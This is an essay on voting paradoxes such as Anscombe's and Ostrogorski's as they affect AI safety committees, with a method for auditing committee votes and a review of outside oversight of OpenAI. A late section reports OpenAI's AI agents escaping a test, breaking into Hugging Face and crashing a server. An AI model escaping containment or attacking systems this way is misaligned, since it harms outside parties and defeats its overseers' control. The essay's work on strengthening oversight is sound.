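When each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, most members can still lose most of a series of decisions, even though no single decision goes against most of the people voting. Unequal voting weights can have the same effect, but the cause and the remedy are different.

### Losing because of the weights

Suppose five members have weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a proposal needs five of the nine votes. The first two members have six votes together, so they win whenever they agree. If they always vote together and the other three always vote against them, three of the five members lose every decision.

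When the first two members disagree, whichever side has at least two of the other three wins, so those three are not null members. If everyone voted by flipping a coin, the first two would outvote the other three in only one decision out of 16. The three lose permanently only if the first two keep agreeing, perhaps because one shareholder appointed both.

A drafter can spot and correct this risk in the charter. With a threshold of seven, the first two members would need a third supporter. But either of them could then block a proposal alone, so giving everyone one vote would be simpler.

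### Losing with equal votes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most voters can lose most decisions even when each voter has one vote. Baharav and colleagues illustrate this with five voters and three questions. In the table below, the voters are members of a safety committee, and the questions are three unrelated requests from management.

| Member | Release a new model | Give an agent internet access | Shorten the next round of tests | Decisions lost |
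| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | |

The committee approves all three requests, although three of its five members would each have refused two of them. The three approvals are the issue-wise majority, which is the majority position on each question taken separately. Anscombe's paradox occurs when a majority of voters each disagree with the issue-wise majority on more than half of the questions. It doesn't require logically connected questions, as the discursive dilemma does, or panels, as a majority inversion does.

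Only two members lose each decision, but the pair changes because D and E win every time, with a different ally each time. Of the 15 votes cast, nine are on the winning side, and D and E cast six of those.

In a larger committee, the share of losers can be higher. Suppose three members of a committee of nine approve all three requests, and the other six approve only one each, with two of them backing each request. Every request passes 5–4, and six of the nine members lose two decisions out of three. Over seven decisions, seven of the nine can each lose four. The paradox is impossible on a committee of three because each decision has at most one loser, so two members can't both lose more than half.

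The rows of the table could also be stakeholder groups with one seat each. Suppose A, B and C represent employees, outside scientists and the public, while D and E represent investors and business customers. A, B and C then lose most decisions, even though the company can truthfully say that a majority of groups supported every decision. If A, B and C each represent 30% of the people affected, 90% of those people belong to groups that lose most decisions.

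### How often it happens by chance

If five members vote on three questions by flipping coins, Anscombe's paradox occurs about 1.5% of the time. We can count the cases by rewording every question on which "no" wins, so that the majority answer is always "yes". Each question then has 16 possible voting patterns, so the three questions together have $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equally likely profiles.

Every one of these profiles has at least nine yes votes, three per question. A member who loses at least two decisions has at most one yes vote. If there are three such members, they have at most three yes votes together, and the other two members have at most six. That makes nine only if two members say yes to everything and each of the other three says yes to a different question. (Four losers would leave at most seven yes votes.) There are ten ways to choose the three losers and six ways to assign them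 a question each, so the probability is

$$\frac{10 \times 6}{16^3} = \frac{60}{4{,}096} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Every case is therefore the table above with the members in a different order or some questions reworded. The same kind of count gives a 2.2% chance that most members lose most decisions on a committee of seven, and 2.7% on a committee of nine. An individual member is much more likely to lose most decisions, with a 23% chance of losing at least two of the three on the committee of five.

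Organised blocs raise or lower these figures, depending on how the bloc works. The next table covers a committee of five voting on three questions, with a coin flip deciding any choice the arrangement leaves open.

| How the members vote | Chance that most of them lose at least two decisions |
| --- | --- |
| All five independently | 1.5% |
| Two always agree | 1.2% |
| Three always agree | 0% |
| Three vote as a bloc and settle its position by majority | 11.7% |
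| Two bring and support only requests that exactly one other member supports | 22.2% |

If three members agree on everything, they win every vote, so most members never lose. If the three have separate opinions but promise to vote with the majority among themselves, two of them can decide a vote against the wishes of the other three committee members. Most members lose at least two decisions if one member of the bloc is outvoted inside it at least twice (probability 30/64) and both outsiders disagree with at least two results (probability 1/4). This isn't strictly Anscombe's paradox, because the committee may be adopting positions that most of its members reject.

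In the last row, two members control which requests come to a vote. If their single ally is a different person each time, the other three lose two decisions each. The table assumes that the ally is random, but if the two plan ahead and know their colleagues' views, they can produce this result every time. The 1.5% figure alone is therefore not enough to tell whether such a result in a real record arose by accident or by design.

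### When another package beats the majority positions

Members may also compare whole sets of outcomes, or packages. If the questions are equally important and each member prefers the package that matches more of their own answers, then A, B and C in the example would all rather reject the three requests than approve them. Rejection would therefore win a vote between those two packages 3–2.

Ostrogorski's paradox is a more general version, in which the issue-wise majority loses a head-to-head vote against another set of outcomes, which need not reverse every decision. Suppose the same committee also takes two unanimous decisions, such as renewing a contract and approving its minutes. A, B and C now each win three decisions out of five, so Anscombe's paradox no longer occurs. But an alternative that rejects the first three requests and keeps the two unanimous decisions would match four of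 each member's five answers, so A, B and C would prefer it and it would beat the issue-wise majority 3–2. Counting routine decisions can therefore hide the fact that most members lost most of the important ones.

The rival package, which rejects all three requests, also loses to another package. A, D and E prefer approving only the release, so that wins 3–2. Approving the internet access as well then beats approving only the release by the same margin, and adding the shorter tests beats that, again 3–2. All three requests are now approved, as they were at the start, and a majority again prefers rejecting them all.

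In general, a package that departs from the majority position on some question loses to the same package with that one answer changed. So only the package that takes the majority position on every question can be a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other package in a head-to-head vote. If that package loses to a rival, there is no Condorcet winner.

Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard, even when all questions are equally important. Researchers therefore don't expect any method to stay fast in every case as the numbers of members and questions grow. Baharav and colleagues suggest that this could also protect the committee's choice, because an opponent would struggle to find a package that defeats it. But the protection is small on a real committee, because ten yes/no questions produce only 1,024 packages, which can all be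 checked in a spreadsheet.

### Conditions that rule the paradoxes out

Wagner (1983) showed in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that the paradox can't occur if, averaged over all the questions, at least three-quarters of voters agree with the outcome. This is the simplest condition that rules it out.

The proof counts winning votes. Let $\lambda$ be the share of members who lose more than half of the decisions, and suppose it is greater than one half. Those members are on the winning side less than half the time, and everyone else is on it at most all the time. The average share of members on the winning side is therefore less than

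$$\lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\lambda) \cdot 1 = 1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

So if the average is three-quarters or more, the losers can't be a majority.

The proof doesn't depend on how the committee reached its decisions, so the rule also applies to weighted votes or to a chair who decides alone. On small committees a lower average is enough. If nine members take five decisions, five members who lose most of them can win at most two each, and the other four can win at most five each. That makes at most 30 winning votes out of 45, so any average above two-thirds rules the paradox out.

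An average majority of three-quarters doesn't rule out Ostrogorski's paradox. In the example with two unanimous decisions, 19 of the 25 votes (76%) are on the winning side. This is enough to exclude Anscombe's paradox, but another package of decisions still beats the one made up of the majority's choice on each question. Baharav and colleagues show that Ostrogorski's paradox can't occur if the majority is at least three-quarters on every question.

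Requiring a three-quarters majority in the charter doesn't stop most members from losing most decisions, because it protects them only from proposals that pass. If a committee of five requires four votes and the same three members support every proposal, every proposal fails and those three lose every time. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) mentions Wagner's rule as one reason why some high-stakes votes, such as constitutional amendments, have a three-quarters threshold. But the rule requires broad agreement with the outcome, which a high threshold can't create.

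In a committee with an odd number of members, most members also can't lose most decisions if the questions can be ranked from least to most risky and each member approves everything up to a personal limit. The majority's answer to each question is then the same as the median member's. Stricter members disagree with the median member only on questions the median member approves, and more lenient members only on questions the median member rejects. Only one of these sets can contain more than half of the questions, so everyone who loses most decisions is on the same side of the median member, and each side has fewer than half of the members.

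The single-switch condition is a broader version of this. It holds if the questions can be ordered, and any of them reworded as their opposites, so that each member's yes answers form an unbroken run starting at either end of the list. Laffond and Lainé (2011), in *Unanimity and the Anscombe's paradox*, recall their earlier proof that no package beats the issue-wise majority under this condition. The condition therefore excludes both paradoxes.

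The committee in the example fails the test. A, B and C each approve a single, different request, so each of the three requests would have to be at an end of the list, which has only two ends. Rewording a question doesn't help, because D and E approve all three. Baharav and colleagues prove that a failure always shows up in a small part of the table, involving either four members and three questions or three members and four questions. Here, A, B, C and D are enough. They also give a fast method for checking the condition and finding the part of the table that violates it.

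Failing the test means that a paradox could occur if different numbers of people held the same opinions or their exact opposites, not that one has occurred. For example, if E left the committee and someone who shared A's views took the seat, the committee would reject the second and third requests. B, C and D would then win only one decision each, so the paradox would remain, but with different losers.

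 If the new member opposed all three requests instead, the committee would reject everything and only D would lose most decisions.

Laffond and Lainé add a condition that is easier to check by hand. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if no two members differ on more than a third of the questions. For large electorates the exact limit is about 41.4%. In the example, A and B differ on two of the three questions, so it fails this condition. Like the single-switch condition, this one depends on which opinions members hold and not on how many hold each, so it still applies after a change of membership if the new members' opinions stay within the same range.

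### When some questions matter more than others

Releasing a model usually matters more than shortening a round of tests. A committee can reflect this by weighting the questions, which is different from weighting the members. A question's weight is its share of the total importance of all the questions, and it affects how satisfied each member is with a package.

Suppose the five members agree that the release accounts for 60% of the total importance and the other two requests for 20% each. A wins on the release, so A now prefers approving all three requests to rejecting them. So do D and E, which makes a majority, and Anscombe's paradox disappears. In other cases, weighting the requests could create a paradox where there was none.

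Baharav and colleagues find that most of the earlier results still hold if all members share the same weights. The single-switch condition still rules out both paradoxes, and so does a majority of three-quarters on every question. Some package also always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the issue-wise majority on more than half of the total weight, though the proof doesn't give a fast way to find it.

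The results are much worse if members choose their own weights. The majority position on a question is then the side with more total weight, so a few members who care a lot can outweigh a larger number who care less. The next table adapts the paper's construction to a committee of five.

| Members | Release the model? | Weight on the release | Publish the test results? | Weight on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
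| Two | Yes | 90% | Yes | 10% |
| Three | No | 55% | Yes | 45% |

The two supporters together put 180 points on the release, and the three opponents put 165 against it, so the weighted majority is for release. But the three opponents consider the release the more important question, so they reject any package that includes it. The release has 69% of the average weight, so any package with majority support must depart from the weighted majority on questions with at least 69% of the weight. These opinions satisfy the single-switch condition, but the condition doesn't prevent this.

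The problem is smaller when no question dominates. If the most important question has an average weight of 10%, at least one package with majority support differs from the weighted majority on at most 55% of the weight. Wagner's three-quarters rule still prevents Anscombe's paradox if it counts weight instead of votes.

Members who choose their own weights also have a reason to exaggerate. If the two supporters had put 55% on the release like everyone else, they would have lost 165 points to 110. A committee that wants to weight its questions should therefore agree on one set of weights, preferably before members know what the requests will be.

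### Looking for a compromise

If most members lose most decisions, the committee can look for a package that stays close to the majority positions but has majority support. Fritsch (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, proves that with $t$ equally important questions, there is always such a package that agrees with the majority on at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{t+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

of them (the brackets mean rounding up). This is two questions out of three, three out of five, or four out of seven.

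On the committee of five, this means refusing one request. If the committee approves the release and the internet access but refuses the shorter tests, A, B, D and E each win two decisions out of three. The package has a 4–1 majority, but C loses all three. If the committee refused a different request, A or B would lose all three instead, so it might choose by lot or take turns.

No better general guarantee is possible. Suppose five members of a committee of nine each support only one of five requests, a different one for each member, and the other four members support all five. Every request passes 5–4. Refusing one request isn't enough, because the first five members would still disagree with at least three of the five decisions, so the committee has to refuse two.

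Because some majorities are larger than others, Fritsch judges a compromise by how many individual votes match the outcome, as well as by how many majority positions it keeps. In an example with nine voters and seven questions, following the majority on every question matches 39 of the 63 votes, but only four voters support the resulting package. Reversing one decision produces a package with five supporters and 36 matches. Reversing two others, on which the majorities are narrower, produces one with eight supporters and 37 matches. The second package departs from more majority positions than the first, but it has more supporters and matches more votes.

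With three questions, a committee that insists on majority support never has to give up more than a sixth of the matching votes. With very many questions, the worst-case loss is between about a fifth and a third.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer show how to quickly find a package that meets the guarantee, but prove that it is hard to tell whether an even slightly better one exists. They suggest that a board of directors could write down every director's opinion on every issue and look for a policy the board as a whole would accept. With ten questions or fewer, the board can list all the packages. The method needs honest answers, and a director who knows how it works could misreport an opinion to get a compromise they prefer.

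### Packages, stored votes and reduced weights

A committee could also vote on the whole package at the end. The three approvals would fail 3–2, which would reveal the problem. But if the requests lapse, the company refuses all three, although a majority supported each one. D and E then lose every decision, and only six of the 15 individual votes match the outcome, compared with nine before.

Package votes also give power to whoever assembles the package. A manager could attach a risky release to several popular measures, so that the committee could block the release only by rejecting them all. A final vote on the whole package is a useful check when the decisions belong together, as in a yearly safety plan. Releases of different models should have separate votes.

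Storable votes let members save votes for the decisions they care about most, so they can reach a compromise without anyone having to calculate it. Suppose each of the five members has three votes to divide among the three requests. B and C use all of theirs against the release, while A, D and E use one on each request. The release fails 6–3, and the other two requests pass 2–1. B, C, D and E each win two decisions out of three, and A loses all three.

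However, two members could use the same method to push a release through against three colleagues who had spread their votes evenly. A safety committee could avoid this by allowing stored votes only against a release. A few members could then hold back the model that worried them most, but they would have no votes left to oppose the next one.

The newest proposal reduces the weight of members who have recently won. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) considers two unrelated votes in a row. Every member has a weight of 1 in the first vote. In the second, the losers of the first keep that weight, while the winners have a weight of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. Earlier work on "minority voting" excluded the winners from the second vote altogether, which risks letting the minority dominate instead of the majority.

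Giving less weight to members who won the first vote has a modest benefit. If 21 members vote at random in the second round, a member who lost the first vote also loses the second 41.2% of the time under equal weights. This falls to 38.7% if the first-round winners have half a vote each, and to 37.7% if they have none. The benefit is even smaller on larger committees.

On a committee of five that splits 3–2 in the first vote, the same calculation gives 31% under equal weights and 25% for any $\alpha$ below two-thirds. Above two-thirds, the reduction has no effect because the same combinations of members still win. Excluding the winners completely protects the losers no better than giving each winner half a vote, and it lowers the winners' chance of winning again from 62.5% to 50%.

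Biard and colleagues find that equal weights still produce the highest total benefit if members care only about their own results. Lower weights can do better if members also dislike seeing their colleagues lose twice.

The rule also rewards dishonest votes, which is a more serious problem for a safety committee. Suppose four of five members support a proposal. One of them can vote against it, expecting it to pass 3–2 anyway, and keep full weight for the next decision. If two of them try this, the proposal fails. The paper describes an equilibrium for members who care only about their own results, in which just enough people vote honestly to form a bare majority. The record would then show a narrow vote for a release that almost everyone supported, and nobody could tell real objections from tactical ones.

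The rule wouldn't help the committee in the example either. If the members take the three requests in order and the winners of each vote have a reduced weight in the next, all three still pass for any $\alpha$ above zero, because B, who lost the first vote, supports the second request, and C, who lost the second vote, supports the third. The second request, for instance, passes by $1 + 2\alpha$ votes to $1 + \alpha$. Reduced weights are better suited to a committee on which the same minority keeps losing.

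| Method | Requests approved | Votes that match the outcome | Members who win at least two decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate majority votes | All three | 9 of 15 | 2 |
| Final package vote, after which the requests lapse | None | 6 of 15 | 3 |
| Compromise with majority support | Any two | 8 of 15 | 4 |
| Stored votes, used as above | The last two | 8 of 15 | 4 |
| Reduced weights for recent winners | All three | 9 of 15 | 2 |

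A compromise does best on the last count, but the committee must decide the three requests together. If they arrive months apart, members can't know which one to refuse. Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner proposed in 2020, is designed for that situation. It takes past decisions into account so that minorities win a proportional share over time.

### Whether losing often is a fault

One could object that a safety committee exists to make correct decisions, not to ensure that every member wins some votes. If the questions have correct answers, a member who often loses may be wrong more often, and a compromise could replace a correct decision with an incorrect one.

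The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose each of the five members is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each request is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A 3–2 majority is then right with probability 70%. The committee can expect to make 2.1 correct decisions if it approves all three requests, 1.7 if it refuses one as a compromise, and 0.9 if it refuses all three.

Unequal weights can also be justified when some members are right more often than others. Weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of five produce the same winning coalitions as weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of four, which is one of the seven rules that can be best for a small panel. If the first two members are right 80% of the time and the other three 60%, the weighted committee is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% under equal votes. When the two outvote the other three,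 they are right about 83% of the time, so the three have no good reason to complain about those defeats.

But the objection depends on assumptions that a company should check. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, a 3–2 vote by members with 70% accuracy isn't strong enough evidence to approve any request. The committee should then refuse all three, which A, B and C would also prefer to approving all three. In this case, the members lose often because the approval threshold is too low.

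D and E may also be winning without good judgement. They approved every request, as two excellent judges of safe proposals might, but so might two people who approve whatever management asks for, and the voting table alone can't show which they are. If they just approve everything, each request has one informed vote in favour and two against, and refusing all three gives the 2.1 expected correct decisions.

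The objection is weakest when members disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. More accurate members can't settle such questions, and a group that keeps losing may reasonably want a compromise. Members can legitimately make concessions on how much risk to accept, but not on whether a safeguard works.

Before changing its voting rule, a company should check whether the members who often win votes ever vote no, and whether they judge test cases with known answers better than those who often lose. If they do judge better, more accurate decisions may justify the other members' losses. If they don't, the company should look at who appointed them and who chooses the questions.

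## Auditing a voting rule and its record

An auditor should examine the voting rule first and then the votes, because checking whether a past decision was valid requires knowing which rule applied that day. A drafter can audit the rule before the committee first meets.

### Reconstructing the rule

The auditor collects every text that affects the count: the charter or certificate of incorporation, the bylaws, the resolution that created the committee, and any contract that obliges the company to follow the committee's decisions. These should show what members vote on, who may vote, each member's weight, the threshold and its base, the quorum, the treatment of abstentions and recusals, and the default outcome. For each item, the auditor should record the clause that supports it and the date that clause took effect.

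Some entries will stay blank. For OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an outsider can fill in the members and the power to halt a release, but not the quorum or the threshold. The auditor should report every blank, because someone will eventually have to settle the missing rule, probably during a dispute. If a clause has two plausible readings, the auditor can apply both to the record and report any decision whose outcome depends on the reading.

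The auditor next lists the coalitions. For a committee of ten, this takes a spreadsheet with 1,024 rows, one for each way the members can vote yes or no. One column adds up the weights of the members who vote yes, and another compares the total with the threshold. The winning row with the fewest yes voters gives the smallest winning group. In every losing row, the members who vote no form a blocking group, so the losing row with the most yes voters gives the smallest blocking group. A member is null if removing their votes never turns a winning row into a losing one. A member has a veto if the row in which only they vote no loses.

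The auditor then repeats the exercise with likely blocs, absences and recusals. For example, a board might have ten members with one vote each, a quorum of six, and a rule that a proposal needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the members present. Recused members don't count as present for either rule. One investor appointed four of the ten, and the auditor assumes that those four attend every meeting and vote together.

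| Meeting | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | What the investor's four can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten members vote | 7 | 4 | Block |
| Two other members are absent | 6 | 3 | Block |
| Three other members recuse themselves | 5 | 3 | Block |
| Four other members are absent | 4 | 3 | Pass or block |

When all ten members attend, the investor's four appointees can block a motion but can't pass one alone. If four of the other six members miss a meeting, the appointees make up two-thirds of those present, which is enough to pass any motion. An auditor who tested bloc voting and absences separately would miss this problem. The charter could prevent it by requiring seven votes whatever the attendance.

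If all votes are equal, an auditor can fill in this table by simple counting. If the weights differ, the auditor has to list every combination of votes, and including absences makes the list longer. If each of ten members can vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away, there are $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million, which a short program can list.

### Bodies too large to list

Every extra member doubles the number of coalitions. A board of 30 has about a billion, and the IMF's Board of Governors, with 191 members, has about $3 \times 10^{57}$. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley dealt with this problem in the early 1960s when they measured the power of US states in the Electoral College. They first used random sampling and later used generating functions, which give exact results.

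A generating function counts coalitions by their total votes without listing them. Suppose a committee has weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and needs six votes. To find how often the member with three votes is critical, leave that member out and multiply one factor for each of the others:

$$(1+x^2)^2(1+x)^2 = 1+2x+3x^2+4x^3+3x^4+2x^5+x^6.$$

In each factor, the 1 represents a no vote and the power of $x$ represents a yes vote. The exponents add up as the votes do, so the term $4x^3$ means that four coalitions of the other members have exactly three votes. The member with three votes is critical when the others have three, four or five votes. This happens in $4+3+2 = 9$ of the 16 coalitions, so this member's absolute Banzhaf index is about 56%. The same calculation gives five out of 16 for each member with two votes, and three out of 16 for each member with one.

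A computer multiplies the factors one at a time and keeps only a running count of the coalitions at each vote total. For 191 members with 10,000 votes between them, this takes about two million additions. The result is exact, so an auditor can use it to prove that a member is null. A second variable can be added to count members as well as votes, since the Shapley–Shubik index and double majorities require both counts.

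Random sampling is less precise, but it works for any rule that can be programmed, including rules with panels or quorums, and it can account for members who tend to agree. The program draws everyone's votes at random, checks which members could have changed the result by switching their own vote, and repeats this many times. After 10,000 independent draws, the estimate of a member's influence is within about one percentage point of the true figure 95% of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as many draws.

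Sampling is bad at finding rare cases. A member who was never critical in 10,000 draws could still be critical in three coalitions out of every 10,000. Vetoes are also easy to miss, because a draw in which everybody else votes yes may never come up. The auditor should test for them directly by checking whether a motion fails when one member votes no and all the others vote yes.

### Checking each decision

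Once the rule is clear, the auditor goes through the record and asks the same questions about every decision:

1. Did every member get the notice that the charter requires?
2. Did the meeting have a quorum when the vote took place, and not only when it opened?
3. Did every member with a conflict of interest stay out, and did those who stayed out give a reason?
4. Does the proposal pass when the auditor applies the charter's base and threshold to the votes?
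5. Did the company do what the result required?

An auditor can't answer all of these questions from the minutes alone. The auditor also needs a register of members' interests to check recusals, and the company's release records to check whether it released a model before the committee voted.

The auditor then looks for patterns across decisions by calculating the share of votes in which each member was on the winning side, comparing the average majority with the three-quarters threshold in Wagner's rule, and running the single-switch test. It is best to do this once with every decision and again without the routine ones, which can hide Anscombe's paradox.

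### A worked example

A hypothetical safety committee has five members with one vote each. Under its charter, a motion passes if more than half of the members present vote for it, with a quorum of three. The company needs the committee's approval to release a model. The committee's log for one year contains six decisions.

| Motion | A | B | C | D | E | Result in the minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
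| 1. Release a coding model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Passed 3–2 |
| 2. Give an agent internet access | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Passed 3–2 |
| 3. Require outside tests of the next model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Failed 2–3 |
| 4. Publish this year's test results | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Passed 3–2 |
| 5. Upgrade the agent without a delay | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed 3–2 |
| 6. Release a voice model | Yes | Yes | Absent | No | Abstained | Passed 2–1 |

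Notice, quorum and recusals are in order for all six. But the minutes wrongly record that the motion to release the voice model passed. Four members were present, so the motion needed three votes, and it got two. Whoever took the minutes counted only the votes cast, and the company released a model that the committee had not approved. The committee should vote again at once, and the company should withdraw the model in the meantime if it still can. The auditor should check earlier years for the same mistake.

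Correcting that result changes who won.

| Member | Votes won according to the minutes | Votes won after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| D | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| E | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

According to the minutes, only C was on the losing side of most votes. After the correction, A, B and C all were, and because they are a majority of the committee, this is an example of Anscombe's paradox. An auditor who calculated each member's share of lost votes before checking the counts would have missed it. The paradox doesn't depend on how one treats the sixth vote, because A, B and C each lost three of the first five motions, on which everybody voted.

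Every one of those five votes split 3–2, so the average majority was 60%. Wagner's rule therefore couldn't have ruled the paradox out.

Baharav and colleagues reduce the single-switch test to finding a suitable order for the questions. The auditor first picks any member, say D, and rewords the questions so that D answers yes to all of them. The rewording doesn't change the test's result, because an order that passes still passes if its last question is moved to the front and given the opposite wording, and repeating that move eventually makes all of D's answers yes. The auditor then looks for an order in which each member's yes answers form an unbroken run from one end.

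No such order exists in this log. Among motions 1, 2 and 4, A disagrees with D only on motion 2, B only on motion 1, and E only on motion 4. All three would have to be at an end of the list, but a list has only two ends. So the members differ in more than how cautious they are, and the paradox could return in another year.

If all five members had flipped coins to vote on the first five motions, there would have been only about a 0.6% chance that most members were outvoted on most of the motions. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although an auditor who looks for enough kinds of pattern will always find a rare one. It would be more useful to ask why D always wins. D may have good judgement, or may help to choose the motions.

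### What the votes leave out

A voting log contains only the questions put to a vote. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers and campaigners who follow OpenAI's restructuring describe what happened beforehand (Not For Private Gain, 2026). On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. It isn't public whether anybody told the Safety and Security Committee about these warning signs. If nobody did, even a complete log of the committee's votes would omit the decisions that mattered most.

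Committees also exert influence without voting. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that many of its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays. An auditor who counted only formal decisions would underestimate this committee's influence.

The auditor can find questions that never reached the committee by comparing its agendas with the company's lists of releases, large training runs and security incidents. Any serious item missing from the agendas needs an explanation. The committee should also record motions that the chair refused to put to a vote.

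Unanimous votes are hard to interpret because members may have settled their differences before the meeting. The doubters may have changed their minds, or they may have given up. Judgments that members wrote down before the discussion would help the auditor tell which. They would help less in detecting strategic votes, since a member who plans to vote against the tests to block a release can also write that the tests are inadequate.

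The hardest problem is that safety committees make few decisions. Suppose an auditor suspects that two members of a committee of five have a secret pact because they voted identically on all five motions in a year. If all five members voted by coin flip, at least one pair would match on every motion 28% of the time. Over ten motions, the chance falls to about 1%. But real members often agree because a question is easy, so agreement in close votes is better evidence of a pact than the total number of matching votes.

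Win rates take even longer to become informative. On a committee of five with equal votes, a member wins about 69% of decisions if everyone votes independently and at random. If three of the others secretly agree to vote together, the member wins only half. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real pact needs about 40 decisions to tell these cases apart. A committee that votes ten times a year would take four years to make that many decisions, and some of its members would probably have left by then. An auditor can learn much more by asking who appointed each member.

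### Whether to publish the votes

Publishing votes lets outsiders repeat the audit. They could recount each decision and see whether management's appointees ever vote against management. It would also be harder for a company to cite its committee's approval of a release while hiding that the vote was close.

But publication can change how members vote, because management can punish members for votes it can see. Publishing names would also raise members' private stakes in how they vote, since a member could point to a no vote if the model later caused harm. Private stakes made members less truthful in Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment. Minutes may also describe weaknesses in an unreleased model that an attacker could use.

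A company can avoid most of these dangers by publishing vote totals without names. If the average majority was at least three-quarters, readers can rule out Anscombe's paradox. In the worked example the average was 60%, so the totals would not rule it out. But totals that included attendance and abstentions would have exposed the miscounted vote.

If the published log replaced names with fixed letters, readers could calculate how often each member was on the winning side. But this would protect anonymity poorly on a committee of five, where one leaked vote may be enough to identify a member throughout the log. It would probably be better to publish totals and attendance soon after each decision, give the auditor each member's vote immediately, and publish those votes by name after a fixed delay. The charter should set the delay so that the company can't choose it after seeing the votes.

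OpenAI's experience suggests committees could keep less secret. Six months after Kolter declined to tell a journalist whether the committee had ever halted a release, he said in court how many formal delays there had been, without naming the models involved or the members who voted for the delays. This disclosure did no obvious harm. He also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its powers, but a chair who still has to work with the company might say that even if there had been some.

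### Who could carry out the audit now

No outsider is known to have audited the votes of an AI company's safety committee. Several people and bodies already have some access to OpenAI, and others may soon get it.

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

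All of these are assessments of models. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An audit of votes would belong in such a check.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in December, on the quality of the company's alignment tests. The safety committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions, but the committee is not being assessed. If an assessor audited the committee, someone else would have to settle such disputes.

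OpenAI says that Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, will include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. That might show what evidence the committee received and when, though not necessarily how its members voted.

The terms would also have to change. OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If that term also covered conversations with committee members, an auditor without the minutes might be unable to publish a member's account of a disputed vote.

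Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over whom the assessors may talk to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from safety researchers, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

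Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term is worth copying because it would let an auditor of votes at least disclose that, for example, they couldn't see the minutes of three meetings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. A company could claim, for example, that its committee held a valid vote in support of every major release in the past year. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

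State attorneys general have more legal power but no explicit right to see votes. The 2025 agreement requires senior people from OpenAI to be available to meet the California Attorney General's office four times a year. Members of the non-profit board's mission and strategy committee, which is separate from the safety committee, must be available twice a year. The office can hire experts at the non-profit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. The agreement doesn't mention minutes or votes.

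A subpoena could in principle reach them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month, and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent about the incident and would continue to share information with the office. No court has tested the allegations yet.

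The lawsuit may still make some votes public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The committee's minutes would be relevant evidence of who knew about the tests and who approved them. Kolter's account of the two delays also became public through a lawsuit, Musk's against Altman.

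Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. If companies treat assessments of models as sufficient, the accord's auditor may never examine a committee's votes. But a committee's approval of a release is a safety control, so an auditor could reasonably ask to test whether it works.

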